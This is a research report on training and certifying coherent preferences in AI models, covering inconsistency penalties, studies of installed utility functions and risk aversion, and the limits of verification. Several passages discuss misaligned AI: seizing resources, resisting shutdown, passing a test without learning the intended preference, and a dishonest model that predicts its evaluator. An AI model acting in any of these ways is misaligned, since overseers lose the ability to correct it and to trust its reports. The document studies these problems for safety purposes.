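Andrews proposes penalizing a model for inconsistent choices during training. A program generates choice problems, the model answers them, and the program computes how far the answers are from having any rational explanation. The developer multiplies that distance by a weight and adds it to the training loss. Nobody has to label the answers, because the program only compares them with each other. Ideal training on a reward model with a KL penalty preserves any cycle in the starting model's log-odds,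 whereas the inconsistency penalty would push against it.

Andrews describes three versions, each based on a theorem about a finite set of answers. The simplest applies to probabilities. Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s that a set of stated probabilities fits some probability distribution exactly when nobody can construct a Dutch book, a combination of bets that makes money from the forecaster whatever happens. The penalty is the largest profit a bettor can guarantee per unit staked. If the model gives event $i$ the probability $p_i$, the penalty is

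$$L(p) = \max_b \min_\omega \sum_i b_i\,\big(\mathbf{1}_i(\omega) - p_i\big), \qquad \sum_i |b_i| \le 1.$$

Here $\omega$ ranges over the possible outcomes, and $\mathbf{1}_i(\omega)$ is 1 if event $i$ happens and 0 if not. The stake $b_i$ is positive for a bet on the event and negative for a bet against it.

Suppose the model gives rain and no rain a probability of 0.6 each. A bettor stakes half a unit against each. If it rains, the bettor loses 0.2 on the bet against rain and wins 0.3 on the bet against no rain. If it stays dry, the two results swap. The profit is 0.1 either way, and no other stakes guarantee more, so the penalty is 0.1. A computer can find the best stakes by linear programming, but it has to consider every combination of events, and 20 logically unrelated events have more than a million combinations.

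### Spending a budget

In the test of preferences, the model spends a budget. Let $x_t$ be the bundle of goods it buys at prices $p_t$, and let $w_t = p_t \cdot x_t$ be the total cost. If the model could also have afforded bundle $x_s$, so that $p_t \cdot x_s \le w_t$, its choice directly reveals a preference for $x_t$ over $x_s$. A chain of such comparisons indirectly reveals a preference for the first bundle over the last.

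The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) requires that whenever $x_t$ is revealed preferred to $x_s$, directly or through a chain, $x_t$ costs at least $w_s$ at prices $p_s$. Otherwise, when the model bought $x_s$, it could have spent less than $w_s$ on a bundle that its choices rank at least as high. Sydney Afriat's 1967 theorem implies that a finite set of choices satisfies GARP exactly when some continuous, increasing and concave utility function explains all of them.

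Suppose the model buys coffee and tea on two days. On each day it buys more of whichever drink costs more.

| Prices of coffee and tea | Bundle bought | Cost of 1 coffee and 2 teas | Cost of 2 coffees and 1 tea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 coffee, 2 teas | 5 | 4 |
| 2 and 1 | 2 coffees, 1 tea | 4 | 5 |

On each day the model paid 5 for its bundle when it could have bought the other day's bundle for 4. Each bundle is therefore revealed preferred to the other, which violates GARP.

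Afriat's theorem also provides a way to prove that an explanation exists. GARP holds exactly when there are numbers $u_t$ and positive numbers $\lambda_t$ such that, for every pair of choices,

$$u_s - u_t \le \lambda_t\, p_t \cdot (x_s - x_t).$$

The $u_t$ are the utilities of the bundles, and each $\lambda_t$ is the value of an extra unit of money. In the example, the inequalities become $u_2 - u_1 \le -\lambda_1$ and $u_1 - u_2 \le -\lambda_2$. Adding them gives $0 \le -\lambda_1 - \lambda_2$, which is impossible. When the inequalities have a solution, a developer can publish it and anyone can check it.

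To turn GARP into a penalty, Andrews uses the critical cost efficiency index. Under this index, $x_t$ is revealed preferred to $x_s$ only if $x_s$ would have cost at most a fraction $e$ of what the model spent on $x_t$. Lowering $e$ removes comparisons, and the index is the largest $e$ at which no violations remain. The other bundle costs four-fifths of the budget on both days, so the index is 0.8 and the penalty is 0.2.

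The index can miss violations when two bundles cost exactly the same. Suppose coffee and tea each cost 1 and the model buys one of each. Later, coffee costs 2, tea still costs 1, and the model buys two coffees. Two coffees would have cost the same as one of each at the original prices, but at the later prices the model paid 4 when one of each would have cost 3. This violates GARP, but even the smallest reduction in $e$ removes the first comparison, so the index is 1 and the penalty is zero. Andrews proves that such ties have probability zero if the developer draws prices independently from continuous distributions, each answer depends only on its own prices and budget, and the model spends the whole budget. Asking each question in a fresh conversation would help meet the second condition, because the model could not adjust later purchases to fit earlier ones.

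### Beliefs and utilities together

A model could have consistent probabilities and consistent tastes but fail to combine them. Federico Echenique and Kota Saito published a test for this in 2015. In the test, the model divides a budget between claims that each pay one dollar per unit in a different circumstance, such as rain or dry weather.

| Price of a rain claim | Price of a dry claim | Rain claims bought | Dry claims bought |
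|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 6 |

These choices satisfy GARP, because the model couldn't have afforded the larger bundle at the prices in the top row. But no single belief about rain explains both rows, at least for an agent that doesn't enjoy risk for its own sake. Buying more rain claims than dry claims when rain claims cost twice as much makes sense only if the chance of rain is at least two-thirds, while buying more dry claims at equal prices makes sense only if that chance is at most one-half.

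Echenique and Saito's axiom detects such conflicts without estimating anyone's beliefs. It applies to any collection of pairs of payoffs, one larger than the other, in which each circumstance and each purchase appears as often among the larger payoffs as among the smaller. When the price of the larger payoff in each pair is divided by the price of the smaller, the product of these ratios must not exceed 1. In the example, one pair is two rain claims and one dry claim, with a ratio of 2, and the other is six dry claims and five rain claims, with a ratio of 1. The product is 2, so the data violate the axiom. Data satisfy the axiom exactly when some set of positive probabilities and some increasing, concave utility function explain every purchase as maximising expected utility.

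The penalty is calculated much like the one for budgets. A pair is kept only if the larger payoff is still larger after multiplication by $e$, and the penalty is one minus the largest $e$ at which the axiom holds. Here the comparison of 6 with 5 is dropped when $e$ falls to five-sixths, so the penalty is one-sixth. Andrews proves that this penalty is zero exactly when the axiom holds, even when there are ties. He knows of no study that has applied such a test to language models.

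### What a zero penalty certifies

A zero penalty proves that the answers the developer collected have a rational explanation (for budgets, this requires the absence of ties), but it proves little about other answers. Suppose a model bought one apple and one pear when each cost 1. The price of apples then rises to 2, and the model has 3 to spend. If it satisfies GARP, it will buy at most one apple, but it could buy one apple and one pear, three pears, or anything in between. If it buys more than one apple, it violates GARP, even though the zero penalty was correct for the earlier data.

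Tests with few budgets are also easy to pass. Andrews cites experiments by Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) in which GPT-3.5 had an average efficiency index above 0.997, higher than that of human subjects in comparable experiments. But he notes that the tests involved only two goods and fairly few budgets. He suggests having another model look for problems that expose violations, which would make a low penalty more informative.

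A zero penalty also doesn't show which utility function the model learned, and some utility functions are useless. For example, a model that always splits its budget equally among all goods satisfies GARP at all prices, because it maximises the product of the quantities, but it would spend as much on confetti as on medicine. Training on the penalty alone wouldn't correct this, and Andrews presents the penalties as a supplement to other training signals.

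He reports no training run, so it is unknown how far training would lower the penalties or whether it would harm other abilities. He cites evidence that training can make probabilities more coherent. For example, Chandak and colleagues trained a model by reinforcement learning to forecast real events, and its violations on Paleka and colleagues' consistency benchmark fell even though the training did not target consistency. Budget choices may be harder to train, because each penalty depends on a whole batch of answers and doesn't show which answer to change.

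### Learning from coherent buyers

Aguiar and Kashaev (2026), in *GARP-EFM*, object to Andrews's penalty because it might interfere with the training algorithm in unexpected ways, someone has to choose its weight, and other researchers have found that the efficiency index is sensitive to how an experiment is designed. Aguiar and Kashaev instead put coherence into the training data.

They started with Chronos-2, an Amazon model that forecasts series of numbers, and fine-tuned it on the purchases of 50,000 simulated buyers, keeping a fifth of them for validation. Each buyer made 50 purchases of three goods. For each purchase, a program divided the budget at random and drew again if the result would have made that buyer violate GARP. (The printed algorithm stops redrawing after a maximum number of attempts, so a few violations may remain.)

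They then tested the model on 154 people from an earlier experiment. The model predicted what each person would buy, given 35 of that person's choices and the prices in the next ones. The error is the average distance between the predicted and actual bundles.

| Choices predicted | Error before fine-tuning | Error after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.53 | 14.09 |
| 5 | 16.97 | 14.04 |
| 10 | 16.83 | 13.92 |
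| 15 | 17.29 | 14.23 |

The improvement is notable because only 20 of the 154 people satisfied GARP themselves. However, when predicting ten choices, the fine-tuned model did worse than the original for 33 people.

It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from coherence. The model also learned from the simulated buyers that people spend their whole budget and that quantities depend on prices. Fine-tuning a second copy on buyers who respect their budgets but violate GARP would separate these explanations, but Aguiar and Kashaev do not report such a comparison.

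Chronos-2 forecasts what people will buy, so the experiment doesn't give it preferences of its own. A good forecast of an incoherent person's choices should be incoherent too. A similar method might teach a language model to choose coherently if the model made purchases itself and trained on a simulated buyer's choices. But training it on a mixture of 50,000 buyers with different tastes might not work, because the pooled choices of consistent buyers can be inconsistent.

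### Installing a known utility function

Buchanan and Foster avoid that problem by training towards a single utility function. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to choose between investments with an expected return of $\mu$ percent and a standard deviation of $\sigma$ percent. The target utility was

$$V = \mu - \beta(\mu^2 + \sigma^2),$$

where a larger $\beta$ means more aversion to risk. They trained one model with $\beta = 0.0001$, which is almost neutral towards risk, and another with $\beta = 0.0045$. Both targets are less risk-averse than the original model, whose choices implied a $\beta$ of about 0.009.

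One example is a choice between an 8% return with a standard deviation of 10% and a 12% return with a standard deviation of 40%. With $\beta = 0.0001$, the utilities are 7.98 and 11.83, so the model should take the riskier investment. With $\beta = 0.0045$, they are 7.26 and 4.15, so it should take the safer one.

Training adjusted the model until its log-odds between the answers "A" and "B" matched a constant multiple of the difference in target utility. Extra terms in the loss penalised other defects, such as favouring an answer because of its position, or letting a clearly inferior third option change the odds between the other two. One term penalised cycles, using nearly the same sum of log-odds this report has used to detect them. The two selected models took about 0.9 and 2.5 hours to train.

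Buchanan and Foster then estimated $\beta$ from choices that were not used in training. In the last three rows of the table, 1 is a perfect score.

| Measure | Original model | Target 0.0001 | Target 0.0045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated $\beta$ | 0.009 | 0.000087 | 0.004560 |
| Variation in log-odds explained by the utility function | 88.6% | 99.9% | 99.4% |
| Equal treatment of identical options | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.987 |
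| Transitivity | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.958 |
| Odds unaffected by an inferior third option | 0.920 | 0.948 | 0.800 |

They report standard errors of 0.000003 and 0.000017, which put both targets outside the estimates' 95% confidence intervals, although they state that both targets lie inside. The practical difference is tiny. Replacing the estimate with the target would change the value of any investment in the test by at most about 0.2 percentage points of return, and by much less for the nearly risk-neutral model. But a certificate of an exact match would be false.

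A penalty on cycles also doesn't guarantee that training will eliminate them. In the model trained towards 0.0045, five of the 120 scored triads were cyclic, and an inferior third option affected the model's odds more than it had affected the original model's. An earlier version, trained without most of the extra terms, had a transitivity score of 0.999 but did worse on the third-option test, at 0.587. Improving one kind of consistency may therefore have harmed another, although the two versions may have been scored on different triads, since a single cycle in 120 would have lowered the earlier version's score to 0.992.

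The strength of the installed preference also affected coherence. When Buchanan and Foster multiplied the target log-odds by 4 instead of 1 in the nearly risk-neutral model, its score on the third-option test fell from 0.948 to 0.496. Both versions used the same $\beta$, so a utility function alone doesn't determine how coherent the trained model will be.

These are good results on a narrow domain. The training data covered returns from 2% to 26% and standard deviations from 10% to 80%, and the test used the middle and lower parts of those ranges. The models had to answer with one letter and no reasoning. The experiment does not show that the models would apply the same utility function to a mortgage, or to an investment described in words.

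### Risk aversion as a character trait

In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried to instil a preference that would carry over to new kinds of decision. They chose risk aversion because it might make a misaligned AI system easier to bargain with. A system that maximises expected resources might accept a small chance of seizing a fortune, whereas a risk-averse one might prefer a modest but reliable payment for cooperating.

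They used the utility function

$$u(x) = -e^{-0.01x},$$

where $x$ is an amount in dollars. For a coin flip between 100 dollars and nothing, the average of $e^{-0.01x}$ is 0.684, so the gamble is worth $-100\ln 0.684$, or about 38 dollars. An agent with this utility function takes 39 dollars over the coin flip, but takes the coin flip over 37. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion, because adding the same amount to every outcome doesn't change the choice. It makes training easier, since a developer can tell which option is right without knowing how much the agent already owns.

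Dhoot and colleagues wrote descriptions of a risk-averse character, with statements such as "I am risk-averse with respect to the resources under my control". They gave one description to a frozen copy of a model, which served as the teacher. Another copy, without the description, responded to open-ended situations about personal finance, grant-making and similar topics, and training moved its token probabilities towards the teacher's. They repeated this with 12 descriptions for each of four models, two Qwen and two Gemma, with 9 to 31 billion parameters.

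The main test used a format absent from this training, in which a model chooses between options with stated probabilities. In one item, the model has 70,000 dollars and two options:

| Option | Chance of a gain | Gain | Chance of losing 70,000 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 86% | 28,000 dollars | 14% |
| b | 78% | 890,000 dollars | 22% |

The correct answer is a, although b has a far higher expected payoff. The target utility function assigns a utility of $-e^{700}$ to losing 70,000 dollars, which outweighs everything else, so the ideal agent chooses the option with the smaller chance of that loss. It would still choose a if b offered a trillion dollars. A model that had learned only to minimise the chance of a loss would also get this item right, so the benchmark has separate items that detect too much caution.

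All four models acted risk-averse when they were given the description. Without it, the trained Gemma models came close to matching their teachers on average, while the Qwen models improved much less. For Gemma, risk aversion carried over strongly from money to computing time, and more weakly to lives saved and to a user's money.

Training also had side effects. All four models became more inclined to prefer immediate rewards, while changes in their attitudes to power and survival were smaller or less consistent. Scores on MMLU-Redux, a general knowledge test, moved by at most 1.5 percentage points on average. Dhoot and colleagues leave open whether the resulting preferences are coherent enough for making deals with the models.

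### Passing only the test

The same experiments show how a model can learn to pass a test without learning the preference it is meant to measure. Dhoot and colleagues compared their method with three others that train directly on low-stakes questions from the benchmark. They then changed the format of the questions, for example by replacing numerical probabilities with words, requiring a tool call, or removing the list of options and letting the model divide a budget freely.

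On the Qwen models, the best character-trained versions made the risk-averse choice 90% and 95% of the time, averaged over four changed formats, compared with only 46% to 57% for the versions trained on the benchmark. When given no list of options, the benchmark-trained versions often answered in the template they had learned and put the entire budget into the gamble, the opposite of the trained preference. But on the Gemma models, benchmark training did as well as character training or better. The 90% and 95% figures also come from the best of 12 versions of each model, so a developer who trained one version should expect lower rates.

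Character training had a similar problem. The larger Gemma model was too cautious on every item where the gamble was close to the target agent's point of indifference. It had apparently learned to avoid risk in general rather than to follow the specified utility function. Its choices could still be perfectly coherent, so a penalty for incoherence would not necessarily correct this.

Any training on a limited set of questions faces this difficulty. Suppose a model maximises one fixed utility function whenever a question lists prices and a budget, but behaves as it did before training in every other situation. Its penalty on budget questions is zero, the same as if it maximised that function everywhere. Training therefore gives the developer no reason to expect the broader preference unless the network happens to generalise that way, as with the maze agents that learned to follow a colour or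 a shape.

Varying the wording and format makes narrow solutions less likely. A developer should also keep some formats out of training and test on them only once, because choosing the version that does best on a held-out format makes that format part of the selection process. It may help to build tests from real work, since a model could learn to recognise artificial ones. In *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), external judges were significantly less likely to identify a test as such when it came from real conversations with software developers than when it came from benchmark tasks.

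### Training for incomplete preferences

Elliott Thornley, a co-author of the work on risk aversion, has also proposed training agents to violate completeness. If an agent has no preference about how long it runs, it has less reason to resist shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes the condition as having preferences only between histories of the same length.

Suppose an agent collects coins in a small grid and can press a button that delays its shutdown. It should prefer a long game with four coins to a long game with three. But it should have no preference between a short game with two coins and either long game, and this should be a gap in its preferences rather than indifference.

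Cullen, Thornley and colleagues train such agents with a reward that shrinks when an agent keeps choosing games of the same length. They compare the coins it collects with the most it could have collected in a game of that length, so a longer game doesn't earn more just by offering more coins. In a simplified version, an agent plays twice and collects every available coin. It earns 1 for each game, but only 0.9 for the second if both have the same length. Always choosing the long game earns 1.9. If the agent can't remember the first game, it does best by choosing each length with probability 0.5, which earns 1.95 on average.

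They evaluate the agents on neutrality, which is highest when an agent is equally likely to choose each available length, and usefulness, which measures how well it collects coins given the length. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the trained agents came close to the maximum on both in grid worlds. Cullen and colleagues' paper, published in April 2026, also extends the approach to language models.

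High neutrality in a single grid doesn't prove that an agent's preferences are incomplete, because an indifferent agent could also choose at random. Adding a coin to the long game would distinguish an indifferent agent from one with incomplete preferences, since only the indifferent agent would switch to the long game.

Like the planning system with the library and the swimming pool, an agent with the intended gap would not fit the Bradley-Terry formula, so training that penalised departures from the formula would push the agent towards a preference about when it shuts down. Before training for coherence, a developer has to decide whether the agent's preferences should be complete.

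The money pump against incomplete preferences applies here too. If the agent accepts half the offers to swap the four-coin game for the short game, and half the offers to swap the short game for the three-coin game, it ends up with the three-coin game a quarter of the time. Thornley's rule about options already turned down would prevent this, but a high neutrality score doesn't show that the agent follows the rule.

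Choosing the length of a game is also very different from accepting shutdown. Real actions usually make shutdown more or less likely without settling when it happens, and a condition on histories of known length doesn't determine how an agent should choose between such risks. Biyani and colleagues test whether a model accepts shutdown by inserting a shutdown request into a recorded task and observing whether the model stops. Applying this test to the same language model before and after neutrality training would show whether the training makes it more likely to stop.

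## What can be proved about a trained model

A model trained to be coherent can still make incoherent choices on questions that its developers never asked. A mathematical proof could rule this out for a stated domain, because it would cover every choice in that domain. No method can determine for every program whether its choices are coherent. A method exists for language models with a limited prompt length, but it would take far too long on most realistic domains.

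### Why no method works for every program

Henry Rice proved in 1953 that if some programs have a certain property of what they do and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has that property. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, points out that properties of a program's description, such as having at most 100 states, fall outside the theorem and are decidable. Transitivity is a property of a program's choices, and some programs have it while others don't, so the theorem applies.

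The proof relies on Alan Turing's discovery that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Let M be any program together with its input. We can then build a chooser that answers questions about three options, A, B and C. Each question also mentions a number $n$, such as a bank balance, and the chooser runs M for $n$ steps before answering.

- If M has not stopped by then, the chooser ranks A above B and B above C.
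- If M has stopped, the chooser picks A over B, B over C, and C over A.

If the program M never stops, the chooser is transitive for every $n$, but if M stops after, say, a million steps, the chooser has cyclic preferences whenever $n$ is at least a million. An algorithm that could decide, for each such chooser, whether it is transitive for every $n$ could therefore decide whether any given program stops, which no algorithm can do.

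Incoherence is easier to prove than coherence. An evaluator who tries every question in turn will eventually find a cycle in the model's preferences if there is one, but the search will never end if there is none.

Rice's theorem does not rule out a proof about a particular program. For example, a program that always picks the alphabetically first option has transitive preferences, because alphabetical order is transitive.

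### A finite check that is too large

The coherence of the chooser above is undecidable only because $n$ can be arbitrarily large. A language model has a maximum prompt length, so in principle someone could run it on every possible prompt and look for violations. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, note that for networks in general, the question is decidable when the input has $L$ bits, because there are $2^L$ inputs to check. They mostly emphasize building systems that always halt, but halting alone does not make coherence decidable, since the chooser above always answers.

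With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{5000}$ prompts of 1,000 tokens. A computer that had checked a billion billion prompts every second since the Big Bang would have checked fewer than $10^{36}$.

The exhaustive check is practical on a small enough domain. With 100 options, one fixed wording and both orders, there are 9,900 prompts. A developer who reads the model's answer probabilities for each prompt can check all 161,700 triples of options, which gives a complete product certificate for that domain with no sampling error. Allowing 20 wordings of each option and 10 ways of asking the question raises the count to about 40 million prompts, which takes a lot of compute but is possible. Allowing 50 tokens of free text before the question multiplies that number by $10^{250}$.

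Even the small certificate depends on how the computer does arithmetic. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) note in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* that with standard floating-point numbers, the result of a calculation can depend on the order of its steps. In the common 64-bit format, $(10^{16} + 1) - 10^{16}$ comes to 0, while $(10^{16} - 10^{16}) + 1$ comes to 1. If a busy server adds the same numbers in a different order, the same prompt can produce slightly different probabilities. The certificate therefore has to fix the order of calculation as well as the weights.

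### Hard cases and existing verifiers

A verifier could avoid running every input by reasoning about the network's structure, but complexity theory suggests that no shortcut works quickly on every network. Many feed-forward networks consist of units that compute $\max(0, z)$, where $z$ is a weighted sum of the unit's inputs plus a constant. These units can perform the logical operations "and" and "not". If $a$ and $b$ are each 0 or 1, then $\max(0, a+b-1)$ is 1 only when both are 1, and $\max(0, 1-a)$ is 1 only when $a$ is 0. A network can therefore evaluate any logical formula, and checking whether some input makes it output 1 means checking whether the formula can be true. Nobody knows a fast way to do this for every formula. The network problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would also provide one for the formula problem and for thousands of others like it.

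A network's inputs can also lie between 0 and 1, and a proof of hardness has to stop these values from producing false solutions. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) does this with a construction that turns a formula into a network with one input between 0 and 1. Certain input values stand for ways of making the formula's variables true or false. The network outputs 0 for at least one input if the formula can be true, and at least 1/2 for every input if it can't.

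Checking coherence is hard for the same reason. Suppose each question mentions a number $x$, and a chooser always picks A over B and B over C. It picks C over A if that network's output for $x$ is below 1/4, and A over C otherwise. The chooser has a cycle for some $x$ exactly when the formula can be true. Anyone given such an $x$ can confirm the cycle with three questions. But a certificate of coherence requires confirming that no $x$ produces a cycle, which is the hard part.

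Bergsträßer and colleagues prove a more extreme result about transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. They study a simplified transformer in which each position attends to one other position, and they allow prompts of any length. Deciding whether such a transformer accepts any input is EXPSPACE-complete, which under standard assumptions means that no algorithm can always do it in less than double exponential time. The problem is this hard because a fairly small transformer can count to $2^{2^N}$, so the shortest input it accepts can be enormous. For $N = 10$, that number is about $10^{308}$. Nobody could write a prompt that long, so a cycle that appeared only after such a prompt would do no harm. The result therefore matters little for a model with a fixed prompt limit, although the NP-hardness remains.

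Trained networks may be much easier to verify than the worst cases. Existing verifiers rely on each unit being either on, passing its sum along, or off, giving zero. Once a verifier fixes which units are on, the network is a linear function that linear programming can check. A network with 300 units has about $10^{90}$ on-off patterns, but a verifier can discard most of them in large groups. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues used this approach in a program called Reluplex to prove properties of 300-unit networks built for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Later verifiers can handle image classifiers with millions of weights, but they usually prove only that no tiny change to a given picture alters its label.

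These methods are far from being able to prove that a language model's preferences are coherent. Large language models have many billions of weights, and a proof of transitivity has to compare the model's answers to several prompts at once. A proof about tiny numerical changes to one prompt would not cover a paraphrase, which replaces many of the tokens.

### Questioning a black box

An outside inspector may have only a model's answers to go on. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) ask whether a person could use a short "driver's test" to verify that a robot shares their values. They count a robot as exactly aligned if, from every state, it does as well as the best possible policy, measured by the person's reward function.

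A tester who can only watch which actions a robot takes cannot verify exact alignment with any finite number of observations, even in a world with finitely many states and actions. A robot that acts at random might choose well every time the tester is watching. For example, if a robot takes the wrong action in some state one time in a thousand, a tester who watches it in that state 1,000 times has a 37% chance of seeing no mistakes.

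The result depends on the robot's randomness and on the tester's limited access. If the tester can read the robot's action probabilities, checking every state of a finite world is enough. A developer who can read a language model's probabilities can therefore verify more than a customer who sees only its answers. The customer can't verify exactly that the log-odds around a cycle of three options add up to zero, although repeated testing can bound the error.

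Brown and colleagues also prove that a short test can be enough to verify that a rational robot's best actions are also best for a person. A rational robot here is one that always picks the best action for some reward function, and they assume this function is a weighted sum of features that the tester knows. In one example, a robot on an island can move over white ground, enter blue water or reach a green goal, and the person assigns these cells rewards of −1, −50 and 50. The robot's weights don't have to match these numbers, as long as its best routes are also best for the person. A few linear inequalities on the weights guarantee this, and each question about which of two routes the robot prefers tests one of them. On this island, two questions are enough. They check that the robot would rather reach the goal than cross more white cells, and that it would rather cross white cells than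 enter the water.

The test is short because all of a rational robot's answers and actions come from one reward function. A few answers narrow down that function, which also determines what the robot does everywhere else. But a robot that prefers green (the goal) to white, white to blue (the water), and blue to green would answer both questions correctly and still choose the water over the goal. The test can't detect this cycle because it assumes the coherence that a certificate would have to establish.

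The assumption of rationality is weak by itself because, as Brown and colleagues note, every policy is rational for a robot whose reward is zero everywhere. The test also requires that the reward depend on known features and that the robot's answers reflect the reward that guides its actions. Yamin and colleagues found evidence that language models' decisions contain information missing from their stated probabilities, which is a reason to doubt that language models meet the last condition.

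If a developer could establish all this by other means, checking the model's values might take very few questions. Brown and colleagues ran tests in a driving simulation where a program with a known reward function stood in for the human. Some of the tests classified every set of reward weights correctly, one with only six questions. A pilot study with real people's preferences produced a test that was 72% accurate.

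### Papers that claim impossibility

Several recent papers argue that nobody can verify advanced AI systems at all. They mostly discuss safety or alignment, but their arguments would also apply to coherence if their assumptions held for it.

Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, argues that developers use machine learning because they can't list all the rules of good behaviour, yet would need such a list to make a trained system safe. Coherence avoids this problem because its axioms fit on half a page. Yao also claims that verifying safety is coNP-complete, or as hard as confirming that a Boolean formula can never be true. That claim assumes that the architecture can produce any yes-or-no function on a large set of inputs, and that a verifier must cover the worst case. Both assumptions are reasonable for a general-purpose verifier, but a developer needs to verify only one network. Yao accepts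 that the verification tool Reluplex has shown promise on specific, bounded problems.

A property can be extremely rare among all possible systems and still be easy to guarantee by design. This weakens another of Yao's arguments, that finding a safe policy is like hitting an infinitely thin target because safe policies have measure zero among all policies. Coherent choice probabilities are just as rare. For three options, the three pairwise log-odds can be any point in three-dimensional space, but the Bradley-Terry formula holds only on a single plane. Every model that gives each option one score and computes log-odds as differences between scores produces a point on that plane.

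Yao adds that, under general conditions, impossibility results for perfect safety also hold for systems that are allowed a small error. Those conditions must exclude the finite world in Brown and colleagues' result, where enough observed actions can establish approximate alignment with high confidence, though no number of them can establish exact alignment.

Gumbau Mezquita assumes that a truly general system can run any program and keep modifying itself. Besides Rice's theorem, he uses a 1950 result by Boris Trakhtenbrot, which implies that no algorithm can list exactly the logical statements that hold in every finite structure. He concludes that no algorithm can certify safety across all finite hardware configurations. But he accepts that safety is decidable for one fixed finite structure, although the check is PSPACE-hard and so can be impractical. His argument therefore doesn't rule out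 a product certificate in principle, since that covers one fixed model.

His result about self-modification is more relevant to real systems. No algorithm can decide in general whether a certified property will survive a system's next change to itself. Developers regularly update their models, and an agent that writes notes for its own later use can change its behaviour without changing its weights. But the result applies to systems that can change in arbitrary ways. A system could instead accept only updates that come with a proof that the property survives, and a simple program could check each proof. Gumbau Mezquita regards such restrictions as a sacrifice, and they would block improvements that nobody can prove harmless.

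*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) is more moderate than its title suggests. Großmann cites hardness results by Katz and others but acknowledges that they concern the worst case and do not make every restricted system or property hard to verify. He also argues that alignment has no fixed target because human values conflict and change. That argument matters less for coherence because the axioms don't mention human values, though people disagree about which axioms to require.

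Two of Großmann's other points apply directly to coherence. Rare failures add up, so a model that violates an axiom once in a million choices will do so about a thousand times in a billion. A guarantee about individual systems also may not extend to a group of them, as majority cycles show.

### What training leaves open

A theorem about finished programs doesn't settle whether a training procedure can be certified, because the certificate has to show something about training. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) address training directly, asking how developers could train a system to report its beliefs honestly, even about matters the developers can't check.

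In one of their examples, a model learns to judge whether pieces of code are correct, and a human engineer grades its answers. Suppose the engineer grades every training example correctly. The model might learn to report whether the code is correct, or to predict what the engineer would say. Both policies earn full marks in training, but they differ on code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice.

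The theorem concerns a training strategy, which is a choice of objective, data and algorithm. Suppose the strategy may produce any agent that performs optimally in training, and the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. The strategy may then produce an agent that predicts the evaluator instead of an honest one. Friedl and colleagues prove this using an agent that maximises agreement with the evaluator in every situation. This agent performs optimally in training because the evaluator is always right there, so the strategy may produce it. They also prove, under some further assumptions, that if the evaluator makes predictable mistakes during training, every agent that performs optimally there is dishonest.

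The word "may" limits the main theorem. Friedl and colleagues call a strategy indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could produce either. They don't estimate how likely the dishonest agent is, so the theorem could hold even for a procedure that produces a dishonest agent in only one in a million training runs. The theorem also allows for developers examining the finished model.

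The theorem concerns fidelity, meaning which goal the agent learns. It does not show that training produces incoherent preferences, since the dishonest agent in the proof maximises one utility function everywhere and its preferences are therefore coherent.

A parallel argument applies to coherence, although Friedl and colleagues don't make it. An agent that chooses optimally in every training situation can have cyclic preferences in all others, and an indifferent strategy may produce such an agent. To rule this out, a developer would have to show that the training algorithm is not indifferent, for example because it favours simple features, as it seemed to in Brown and Young's maze agents. No one has proved that this must happen in a language model.

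### Building from proved parts

Melo and colleagues take Rice's theorem as a reason to build systems that have the desired property by construction, rather than try to verify arbitrary ones. Developers can start with components that provably have the property and combine them only in ways that provably preserve it, so every resulting system has it too. For example, averaging the scores of several models preserves transitivity, but majority voting may not.

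Gumbau Mezquita objects that finite, halting designs make only one structure decidable at a time, while a self-modifying system needs a guarantee for whatever it becomes next. This is a fair objection to a permanent guarantee, but a product certificate doesn't provide one.

Melo and colleagues also propose a filter. A judge program checks each output of the network and replaces any it rejects with one it is known to accept. Nobody has to verify the network, but the judge must be correct and the network must always finish running. A judge that checks one answer at a time can't detect a cycle, which takes at least three answers, so a filter for transitivity needs a record of earlier choices. If the record already ranks the two options, directly or through a chain of choices, the filter returns the higher-ranked one. Otherwise it lets the model choose and adds the choice to the record. The table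 shows this for a model with cyclic preferences.

| Question | Model's own choice | Implied by the record | Answer given |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B? | A | Nothing | A |
| B or C? | B | Nothing | B |
| C or A? | C | A over C | A |

No answer can complete a cycle, because the filter accepts a new choice only when the record doesn't already imply the opposite. This proof works for any model, however large.

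The guarantee makes the system less faithful to the model, since the filter sometimes overrides what the model would choose. The ranking also depends on the order of the questions. If "C or A?" had come first, followed by "A or B?", the system would have ranked C first and B last. Two copies with separate records could therefore rank the same options differently, and a trader who dealt with both could exploit the difference. The filter must also recognise an option when it is worded differently. If a language model does that job, the proof again depends on an unverified component.

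A proof can also fail when an agent runs in a loop. Melo and colleagues point out that an agent that keeps calling a language model until it finishes a task may never stop, in which case the judge has no final output to evaluate. They suggest limiting the number of steps.

### A planner with an explicit utility function

A more ambitious design takes the final choice away from the trained network. Großmann discusses a 2024 proposal by David Dalrymple and colleagues, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which combines a world model that predicts the effects of actions, a specification that defines what counts as safe, and a verifier that provides a guarantee that holds if the other two are right. Großmann objects that an accurate world model is a strong assumption in an open and changing environment.

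A planner with an explicit utility function fits this design. It gets its probabilities from the world model and picks the action with the highest expected utility from a list. Like the separate decision rule described earlier, it is coherent by construction. The program can be short enough for Lean to check in full, so trusting this step doesn't require analysing a neural network.

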